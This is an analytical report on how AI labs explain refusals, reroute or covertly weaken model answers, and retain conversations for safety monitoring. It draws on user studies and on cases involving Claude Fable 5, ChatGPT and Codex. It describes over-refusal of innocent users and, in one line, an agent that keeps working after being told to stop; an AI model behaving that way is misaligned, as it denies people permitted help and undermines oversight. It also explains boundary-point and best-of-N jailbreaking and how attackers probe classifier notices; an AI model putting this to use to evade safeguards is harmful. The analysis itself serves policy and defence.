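The reason a model gives for refusing also affects how the user sees herself and the lab. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies with a scheme based on research into how people decline requests. Calling a request unethical puts the responsibility on the user, citing a policy puts it on the lab, and claiming to be unable puts it on the model's limits.

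The refusals gave an ethical reason in 70% of cases, cited a policy in 6%, claimed inability in 1% and gave no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide or self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance advises against judging people who are suicidal or self-harming.

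These counts describe what models write, not how users react. A moral tone may be fitting when someone asks where to stab a person, but an innocent request can look like a harmful one and draw the same reply. A man interviewed by Tang and colleagues mentioned to a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt patronised, and the misplaced refusal also made him wonder what "they" would do with his information, although the company's handling of data is separate from its filter's accuracy.

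Some interviewees preferred wording that blames the system. One liked how the companion app Replika apologises that it is "still learning how to talk about this topic." This spares the user's feelings, but it is false if the company blocked the topic on purpose, and a lab that said it in that case would risk its reputation for honesty. The lab could get much of the same benefit by saying truthfully that the topic is blocked by an automated filter that also stops many harmless questions.

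### What refused users do next

Users may keep using a model even if they rate its refusals poorly. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports that refusals on ethical grounds won only 8% of the time, compared with 36% for standard replies. That gap probably overstates the harm, because a refusal on this site usually appears beside an actual answer.

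Kireyev measured whether users kept talking to a chatbot after it refused a request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did next approximates an experiment without a lab having to run one. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversation logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

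For one model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but only about 3 points of that gap remained after adjusting for differences in prompts, because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the reply. The effect also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of continuing by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in conversations selected for risky prompts.

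Some users who stayed were still dissatisfied. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of messages following a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. The logs come from research-oriented sites with many enthusiasts and mostly involve older models, so the figures may not apply to today's paying subscribers.

The frequency of refusals may matter as much as their wording. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people read and rate 18 replies each. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a short explanation. With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

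The groups did not differ in their overall ratings of the system, which included its trustworthiness. This is mildly reassuring for labs, but the AI in this experiment refused because it lacked the information to answer. That kind of refusal casts no suspicion on the user and gives her little reason to ask whose interests it serves. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A model tuned purely on user satisfaction would therefore learn to refuse too little.

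### Why most refused users are innocent

If explanations lose their effect when refusals are frequent, a lab has to refuse fewer harmless requests. Better accuracy greatly reduces the number of people refused, but the proportion of them who are innocent falls surprisingly little.

Suppose again that misuse is very rare, at 100 of every million sessions, each from a different user. A classifier, also with invented rates, catches 95% of the misuse and flags 4% of the rest:

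- misusers flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- innocent users flagged: 999,900 × 0.04 = 39,996

If the lab cuts false positives by 85% without missing any more misuse, it flags about 6,000 innocent users instead of 39,996, or about 34,000 fewer. But 98% of the people it still flags (6,000 of 6,095) are innocent. For misusers to make up even half of those flagged, the classifier could flag only about one innocent session in 10,500, which would require cutting false positives by more than 99.7%.

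The lab should therefore write its refusals for innocent readers even after a large improvement. At these rates, a notice that implies bad intent would wrongly accuse 98 of every 100 people who see it.

The filter would also interrupt some users much more often than others. If it interrupted 4% of sessions, someone with 100 sessions on varied subjects would expect four interruptions, and fewer than one after the improvement. A biology student whose sessions all touch on sensitive topics might have been interrupted almost every time, and no explanation is likely to make up for that.

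### Anthropic's biology safeguards

When Claude Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all queries from biology users. Anthropic explained that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon. Legitimate and dangerous work are also hard to tell apart in biology. People who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

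The company could have waited for a more precise classifier, but it estimated that waiting would delay the model's release by weeks or months for everyone. It chose to block too much at first and narrow the filter later.

The drop in fallbacks to a weaker model after the August update suggests how much the first version overreached. About 85% of the original fallbacks in Anthropic's tests involved requests that it later decided to allow, apart from any dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic did not say how many innocent people the remaining fallbacks affect. The invented example suggests that these people could still greatly outnumber the misusers, because real attempts to build biological weapons must be very rare.

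The change helped some users much more than others. People with everyday health questions, and many healthcare workers, should now rarely trigger the filter. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore did least for the researchers who stood to gain most from the stronger model, and better wording can't help them much.

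The early restrictions had a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. He has a business interest in customers using several models, and his remark was about safety interventions in general. He did not suggest that those users thought Anthropic dishonest. The company had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time, so users could see the August update as a promise kept. They could not have seen it that way if Anthropic had first described the broad filter as precise.

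### Choosing what to send

A flat refusal makes the most sense when someone has stated a plan to hurt people. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy calls for a courteous refusal in that case, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Few innocent users will see such a reply, and a short one gives an attacker little to argue with. A flat refusal is a poor response to ambiguous requests, because users rate it worst and most of them mean no harm.

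Adding a reason to a refusal takes little effort. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, it recovered more than half of the loss in perceived transparency but less than a quarter of the loss in satisfaction, because users still had no answer. A very exact reason could show an attacker what to change, so naming the blocked topic is probably safer than identifying the words that triggered the filter.

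For most requests with both harmless and harmful uses, the best default seems to be for the model to answer in part and tell the user that it has left something out. Innocent users then get some help and know they may need another source for the rest. But this works only if the model can reliably separate general knowledge from operational detail, and it does little for specialists, who usually know the general part already.

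When a model leaves something out of an answer, a sentence admitting the omission is worth including, even if it lowers satisfaction somewhat. Silent partial compliance got the best ratings of any refusal and accuses nobody, and an attacker may not realise that anything is missing. If each user asked only one sensitive question, a lab might well do better by staying silent. But labs depend on subscribers who come back every day, and once those users recognise unadmitted omissions, the lab faces much the same objection as it would to covert degradation.

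A model can also ask why the user wants the information before it decides whether to refuse. Users interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted this, and the clinicians said they would do the same with a patient. The users also wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal, so that a later refusal would not feel like a betrayal. A clarifying question is useful when the main danger is misunderstanding, as with the man who mentioned alcohol. It offers little protection against someone planning a biological attack, who can lie. For such topics, a lab needs evidence of who is asking, which trusted access is meant to provide.

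## Switching, slowing or weakening the model

Users know when a model refuses them, but when a lab switches them to another model, slows the service or weakens a reply, they still get an answer that looks complete. They may not notice the difference, because the quality of language models' answers varies anyway, so they depend on the lab to tell them. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, labs sometimes told users immediately, sometimes late or only if they asked, and in one case Anthropic decided not to tell them at all. These cases are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of those approaches, though the restrictions also differed in other ways.

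### Claude Fable 5, day by day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed three areas in which the company would switch users to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify them: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

Anthropic left a fourth area out of the post and described it only in the system card, the long technical document it publishes with each major model. It wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building infrastructure to train large models or designing the chips they run on. Users would stay on Fable 5 and see no notice.

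*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the passage, including the methods Anthropic planned to use. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a lab can switch on for selected requests.

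Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it feared that other developers would use the model to build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would stop people who ignored the ban.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some accounts give 0.05%, but the figure is 0.03% in the launch text that Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic gives no percentage for the visible safeguard that replaced the hidden one.

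Weakening a small share of all traffic can affect much of one team's work. If the weakened 0.03% of traffic all came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI are likely to be heavy users, but it could still have been enough to disrupt a project.

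Objections spread within hours. Dean Ball called the secret degradation "shockingly hostile", according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026), and said it could silently damage work like his and might interest antitrust authorities. Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, thought Anthropic was starting to pull the ladder up behind it. (WinBuzzer describes the safeguard as a measure against distillation, but distillation had a separate, visible safeguard.) In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't simply built a classifier that downgraded AI research requests, as it had for the other areas. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his professional work.

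These critics objected to both the limit and its secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* separates the two complaints and suggests that either one alone would probably have caused an uproar. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher whom Goldman quotes, objected mainly to the limit, so telling users about it would not have satisfied him. He joked that the model would turn "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease, and argued that concentrating these abilities in one company slows science.

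On Wednesday 10 June, Willison wrote that he believed Anthropic had never announced such silent interventions before. Late that evening, California time, the company reversed the policy and said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify users every time. Anthropic apologised in the statement, which frb posted to Hacker News in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, and warned that the visible version would flag more requests that were harmless until the classifiers improved. It also told users they could report mistakes with a command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form.

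According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which the company revised on Thursday, people using its apps now see which model handled their request. Developers who use the API, which lets their own software call the model, instead get a refusal with a reason and a category, unless they have set up an automatic switch.

Anthropic gave the press another reason for the limit. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode an American and allied lead in chips and the software that runs them. This fits the original worry about developers who ignore the terms of service. But a reason first given during a dispute is easier to dismiss as an excuse, even if the company had it all along.

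On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The visible policy had been in place for about two days before the suspension, so usage figures from that June can't show whether the policy restored trust.

### Anthropic's case for hiding the safeguard

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy, which was that visible notices help attackers get past classifiers. Attackers send a request, see whether the lab flags it, change the wording and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, automated this process with a method called boundary-point jailbreaking. The method can find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

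When a safeguard is hidden, users can't easily tell whether it caused a bad answer. Suppose a rival company asks Anthropic's model for code to spread a training run over thousands of chips, and the code turns out to be slow. Anthropic may have weakened the model, the engineers may have worded the request badly, or the problem may be hard. Finding out which could require an expensive test, which the company would have to repeat each time it reworded the request.

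A safeguard also needs a smaller margin if attackers can't find its edge. Anthropic said that hiding this one let it target the safeguard more narrowly and launch quickly with very few false positives. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted this reasoning in his review of the system card, also titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought the hidden version was the most user-friendly one that met Anthropic's requirements, judging only by the answers people received. A visible filter has to cover more requests, so more harmless users lose access to the stronger model.

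He also said that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, not with an unrestricted version that Anthropic would never have released to the public. Opus 4.8 was still on sale under the same conditions as before, so on this view, someone who received a weakened answer about training infrastructure had lost nothing she had before. That holds only if the weakened answer was at least as good as one from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison.

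The argument has weak points even on security grounds. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hiding safeguards works better, Anthropic didn't also hide the ones against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. One reader added that a Chinese lab would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model do AI research would struggle to recognise the weakened version. That seems right for a single answer, but a well-funded lab could run the same tasks on other models. If Fable 5 beat them everywhere except in work on training infrastructure, the lab would have a good clue that its answers there were being weakened.

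Anthropic said robust visible safeguards take time to get right, which suggests that speed mattered as well as security. Yet it announced a visible version within two days by accepting more false positives, a tradeoff it had already made for biology and could have made here at launch.

### The cost to people outside the 0.03%

The 0.03% estimate covers only the answers Anthropic expected to weaken. Many more people had reason to wonder whether their own answers had been weakened, and an example with invented rates shows how widespread that doubt can be.

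Suppose an ordinary answer is poor 5% of the time and a deliberately weakened one is poor 50% of the time. A user who knows that Anthropic weakens 0.03% of requests, and has no reason to think hers are unusual, receives a poor answer. The chance that Anthropic weakened it is:

(0.0003 × 0.50) ÷ (0.0003 × 0.50 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.3%

She can safely blame the model. Now suppose that she works on machine learning. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her team is among the affected organisations, where the safeguard might weaken 30% of requests. For her, the chance that any one request is weakened is 3%, and after a poor answer it becomes:

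(0.03 × 0.50) ÷ (0.03 × 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 24%

Her suspicion is reasonable even if her team is not affected, because she has no way to rule it out. She doesn't need to think that Anthropic lied about the 0.03%, only to be unsure whether her team's work would trigger the safeguard, which was hard to tell. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends who do safety research whether their work would trigger it. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use the model as a result.

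Mowshowitz concluded that this doubt did more damage than a broader visible filter would have done. He imagined a hidden filter that catches 0.03% of requests but makes users worry about 3%, and a visible one that catches 0.3%. In a million requests, the hidden filter would weaken 300 answers and leave users worrying about 30,000, while the visible one would openly downgrade 3,000. If a weakened answer and an open downgrade do a user about the same harm, the hidden filter is worse once each worry does more than 9% as much harm as a downgrade (2,700 ÷ 30,000). A worry could easily do that much harm if the user spends a few minutes checking a doubtful piece of code. These rates are guesses, and a worry rate of 0.3% would favour the hidden filter.

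Hidden false positives are also hard to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" on the Wednesday of the dispute, the safeguards switched the user to the weaker model. The next day the same question got a normal answer. The mistake was embarrassing, but people could see it and complain. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answer instead, it would probably have passed for a dull reply. After the reversal, a reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was so good that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

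Hidden safeguards can also mislead researchers who measure models. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, the unrestricted model scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic could attribute much of Fable 5's shortfall to its safeguards because it knew that 20.9% of the runs had switched to Opus 4.8 partway. An outside tester who met a hidden safeguard would have recorded the lower score as the model's real ability. When switches are visible, testers can at least report how often they occurred, though The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* observes that Anthropic can still change the score by retuning the classifiers at any time.

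The hidden safeguard also gave some reason to worry about side effects. Anthropic disclosed in the revised system card that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The company therefore tracked signs of distress in the model and found no increase with the version it launched. A user who suspected that a hidden intervention had damaged unrelated work could not have checked.

Mowshowitz fairly objected to the critics that every lab trains its models to avoid some subjects or handle them badly, and users aren't told about that either. But this training is a milder problem because it usually affects all users in much the same way, so testers can find the gap and publish it. The Fable 5 safeguard singled out certain requests as they arrived, so one user's result was a poor guide to what another would get.

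On balance, the critics had the stronger case, at least for a product that people use for serious technical work. Secrecy would be easier to defend if the harm were more certain, the boundary were clearer and an outsider could confirm it. Anthropic had expressed doubt about how severe the risk was, and AI research has no clear boundary between frontier development and other work.

After the reversal, users still had to take Anthropic's word that a notice would appear every time. The company had shown that it could weaken a model covertly, and nobody outside it can confirm that it always gives notice. Some people replying to the announcement welcomed it because they could now tell which model had answered, while another told the company that it had burned its trust to the ground. Both reactions make sense, because users learn of some switches from the notices, but whether they believe there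 are no others depends on what they think of the lab's integrity.

### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

OpenAI's rerouting of emotional conversations had a more sympathetic purpose and was less secret. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which take longer to reply. The parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company a week earlier.

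Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models for individual messages when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional subjects. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had announced the policy and didn't instruct the model to conceal a switch. But the menu still showed the model the user had picked, and she wouldn't think to ask about a switch unless she already suspected one. Many of these users had protested in August to get GPT-4o back and were paying for it, so a silent switch was likely to look to them like a way of withdrawing it again.

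The purpose of the switch also affected how users read it. Anthropic limited Fable 5 to protect other people from what a user might build, whereas OpenAI was trying to protect the user from harm in her own conversation. OpenAI's purpose should have counted as evidence of benevolence, but someone who was grieving and not in danger might well feel that the company had judged her unstable and replaced the voice she trusted when she needed it. The switch was also most likely to affect the people most attached to the model, because they brought it their most emotional conversations.

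A reasonable argument for keeping such a switch quiet is that a banner announcing a safety intervention could shame someone in distress or end the conversation. One woman in the interviews on emotional support described earlier felt ashamed when a chatbot refused her outright, though she later came to prefer refusals she could recognise. A small label naming the model would avoid most of this problem, since it doesn't mention the user's state of mind. Nobody appears to have tested whether distressed users react better to a label, a fuller explanation or silence.

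Wu's study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o covered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. The largest theme, at 15.3% of posts, was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. This supports the view that the dispute had become partly about integrity, though most posts were mainly about something else.

Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtags, which leaves out people who accepted the switching or never noticed it. The accounts posted about ten times each on average, and a few prolific protesters could have a large effect on the totals. The collection also covers two removals of the model, so the 15.3% does not measure the reaction to rerouting alone.

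Lai's study of the August 2025 protest helps explain why people cared so much. Some had built GPT-4o into their work, while others thought of it as a companion. But the protest came before the rerouting began, so the posts show what users thought they were losing when OpenAI removed the model. It is unknown whether the same people would have accepted occasional, clearly labeled switches.

### Codex, where the notice came late

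In February 2026 OpenAI began rerouting requests that looked risky in Codex, its programming tool, from the newly released GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The rerouting started before users received notices about it.

Here the lab had a clear safety reason and, as far as the public record shows, no plan to keep individual switches secret. The missing notice looks more like unfinished engineering than concealment, which would make it a competence violation. However, a programmer at the time has the same experience whether the notice is late or the policy is hidden. She chooses one model, the work gets worse, and she learns from her own testing or from other users that a different model may be responsible.

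When a user learns late that a tool has been switching models, she also has to wonder whether the weaker model produced each disappointing result since the launch, and she can't tell unless the tool kept a record. OpenAI could have limited this doubt by telling each affected user which sessions it had rerouted. A general announcement leaves unaffected users with the same doubts as affected ones, much as in the Fable 5 example.

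The simplest remedy is to delay switching models until the notice that informs users of the switch works. If the danger is too urgent for that, refusing the request puts trust at less risk than switching models without notice, because users can see from even a clumsy error message that something has happened. In the short run, though, a refusal is worse for anyone in the middle of a long task, who might prefer a weaker model to none.

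### When the real reason is capacity

Labs also slow or weaken their products to cope with demand, shorten waiting times or save money. Running a large model takes scarce computing power, and a smaller model or shorter reasoning uses less. To users, these measures look much like safety restrictions.

Developers had made similar complaints about Anthropic before Fable 5. Goldman reports a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 after the company quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said had made it worse. That April, Anthropic traced the problems to several changes, including a software bug and a lower default level of reasoning, which it had introduced to reduce long waits. None of these was a safety measure. In September 2025, after an earlier series of complaints, the company had written that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day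 or server load. A lower default setting doesn't strictly contradict that statement, since users could raise it, but someone who had spent weeks with a worse tool might see little difference.

When a lab quietly cuts quality to save time or computing power, its later safety claims become harder to believe. A user who has never known a lab to do this will probably accept that a model switch is about safety. Once she has seen it happen, she will give more weight to the possibility that it is happening again. She can't examine the classifier or the lab's computing budget to find out, so she may doubt the safety claim even if it is entirely true.

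Some of the damage comes from secrecy about a shortage rather than from the shortage itself. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic said that demand would be hard to predict, that subscribers would have the model at no extra cost only until 22 June, and that it would announce changes in advance. Customers may have disliked the limit, but it gave them no reason to doubt explanations of other limits. In the replies that frb collected, one developer who welcomed the visible safeguards asked Anthropic to end silent changes to usage quotas next. He evidently saw hidden safeguards and silent quota changes as parts of the same problem.

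A lab can make its safety explanation more credible by charging the cheaper model's price for rerouted answers and saying so in the notice. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a lab that charged the Fable 5 price for an answer from Opus 4.8 would profit from every false positive. Charging the lower price removes that incentive. It doesn't prove that the switch was necessary, because the lab still frees computing power, but it addresses the most obvious suspicion.

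Apple's slowing of old iPhones shows how a true technical explanation can fail to convince people who have already discovered the change. In December 2017 John Poole of Primate Labs, which makes software for testing device speed, published results suggesting that some iPhones had become slower after software updates. Apple then confirmed that it had been slowing phones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down unexpectedly. The explanation was technically sound, but Apple gave it only after someone else had found the evidence. Many owners had long suspected the company of slowing old phones to sell new ones, and it did profit when people replaced their phones.

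Apple apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and added a screen that showed the battery's condition. Owners could also turn off the slowing. In 2020 the French consumer protection authority fined Apple €25 million for failing to tell customers that updates could slow their phones, not for slowing them. That year Apple also agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action in the United States.

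Anthropic had a security reason for silence, because people might try to evade its restriction, while Apple had no such reason when it slowed phones with worn batteries. But hidden weakening is harder to prove in a language model than in a phone. Anyone can run the same speed test on two phones and compare the numbers, whereas a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This also makes it harder for an innocent lab to clear its name. If a restriction is there to stop biological attacks, a lab can't offer everyone a switch that turns it off, which was Apple's best remedy.

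### What notice changes on social media

Social media companies have faced a similar choice for years. A platform can remove a post and tell its author, or it can quietly show the post to fewer people, a practice users call shadowbanning. Like a user who gets a weakened answer, the author then sees nothing unusual except a disappointing result.

Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reported in *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022) that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. Some were surely right and others had written posts that few people liked, but they had no reliable way to tell which. In *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West studied 519 people who had experienced content moderation and found that many developed their own theories about why it had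 happened, such as political bias at the company. When a company doesn't fully explain its actions, users come up with their own explanations, which aren't necessarily charitable.

Removing posts openly and explaining why seems to work better. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users were less likely to have later posts removed when moderators explained a removal. Automated explanations did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for labs because they could never write millions of notices by hand. In a separate survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, Jhaver and colleagues found that those who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair.

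This evidence is only suggestive, because moderators chose which removals to explain and may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn. Reddit's moderators are also mostly volunteers, so the results are weak evidence about trust in a company. Someone who learns that a forum bans links can leave them out next time, but a virologist still needs to ask about viruses, so an explanation can help her understand a restriction without making it less of an obstacle.

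Explanations presumably reduce later removals by teaching people where the limits are. That is their purpose on a forum, but when an AI lab explains its restrictions, a person looking for help with a cyberattack can learn the limits too.

### What to put in a notice

A notice should tell users enough to judge the answer they received without showing attackers how to get a better one. The table shows what each piece of information offers users and attackers.

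| Information in the notice | What a harmless user gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answered | She can judge the reply, repeat the task elsewhere and keep test results separate | Confirmation of a flag |
| The cause: safety, capacity or a fault | She knows whether to appeal, wait or retry | A way to ignore ordinary faults while probing |
| The broad topic | She can see whether the filter misread her | A clue about which filter to work around |
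| How long the switch lasts | She knows whether later replies are affected | Very little |
| The price of the weaker answer | She can see that the lab does not charge extra for a downgrade | Nothing |
| A way to appeal | She can correct a mistake | A channel for false appeals |
| The exact words or risk score that caused the flag | She can rephrase quickly | Close guidance on evasion |

As with refusals, it is best to leave out the exact trigger, but for most restrictions everything else seems worth telling users. The model's name matters most and should appear beside the answer. When software calls a model automatically, nobody may be reading the screen, so the lab should also send the information in a form the software can record.

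How long a switch lasts deserves more attention than it usually gets. One user complained after the Fable 5 reversal that he now had to stop the reply, return to the menu, select Fable again and retry. A notice showing whether the next message would return to Fable, with a button to stop the current reply, would have spared him some of those steps. It would not have helped with his main complaint, that he hadn't asked for Opus.

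An attacker can learn from even a brief notice whether each attempt was flagged, even if the lab withholds the details. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰), although real classifiers are much less orderly. A lab can make the answers harder to collect by limiting accounts that trigger many flags, as OpenAI does with its checks, but that will also slow down a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

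For a few dangers, a lab might wait until the end of each week to tell users which answers came from a weakened model. An attacker who needed twenty successive results from one account would then wait twenty weeks for them, while an honest user could eventually find out which work to check. The delay would still harm anyone who relied on a weakened answer in the meantime, and an attacker with many accounts could test several approaches at once. No lab is known to have tried this. An immediate switch or a refusal is safer for medical questions and software already in use, where a week is too long to rely on a bad answer.

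## Storing conversations for safety monitoring

Data retention affects every conversation a customer has, including the great majority that no filter flags, while a refusal or a model switch affects one request at a time. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models. The hardest customers to satisfy were firms that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing.

### What a single exchange can't show

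Labs want to keep conversations because some misuse is visible only across several of them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

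Storing conversations lets a monitoring system combine clues that are too weak to act on individually. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.03%, which is far too low to act on, and a system that discards each exchange after checking it never gets past that figure. After ten such questions, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance is about 86%.

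The clues are rarely independent. A consultant hired by a bank to test its network might ask all ten questions in a week. But an earlier conversation may also help her by showing that the bank asked for the test.

Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, hoping that the model will eventually answer. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that judges each request separately misses the pattern of near-identical failures, which is easy to spot in a stored record.

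Monitoring can protect the customer too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved login credentials stolen from businesses. A thief using a firm's account looks like the firm except for a change in the pattern of activity. OpenAI adds the risk that, without any attacker, an AI agent keeps working on a task after someone has told it to stop.

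Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. That is hard to dispute, but the labs and their customers disagreed about how much the system has to retain, who should store the record and who may read it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required all prompts and answers on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, whichever cloud service the customer used. The rule applied even to organisations whose contracts promised zero data retention, meaning that their prompts and answers would not be stored after processing.

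By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. The company's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

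The rule did not apply to older models, and customers could turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in their others. Even so, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud, limited its employees' use of the model.

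CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and describes banks, healthcare providers and law firms as unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That is probably too broad, since the GDPR does not ban a supplier from storing data for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more carefully calls such storage awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

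In a risk report that August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. A lab that expects a safety rule to hurt its business has a good answer to anyone who suspects it adopted the rule for profit. But customers whose own obligations ruled out the storage still could not accept the rule, whatever Anthropic's motive.

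### Moving the records to the customer

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a competing approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company said it could look for patterns across interactions without letting its staff see the content, so it could keep offering zero data retention. Microsoft was among the early testers. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

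Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards along with Claude Fable 5.1. Competition may have hastened the announcement, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers about the design, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks, and thirteen days is very little time to do that.

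The table compares the June rule with the two newer designs.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
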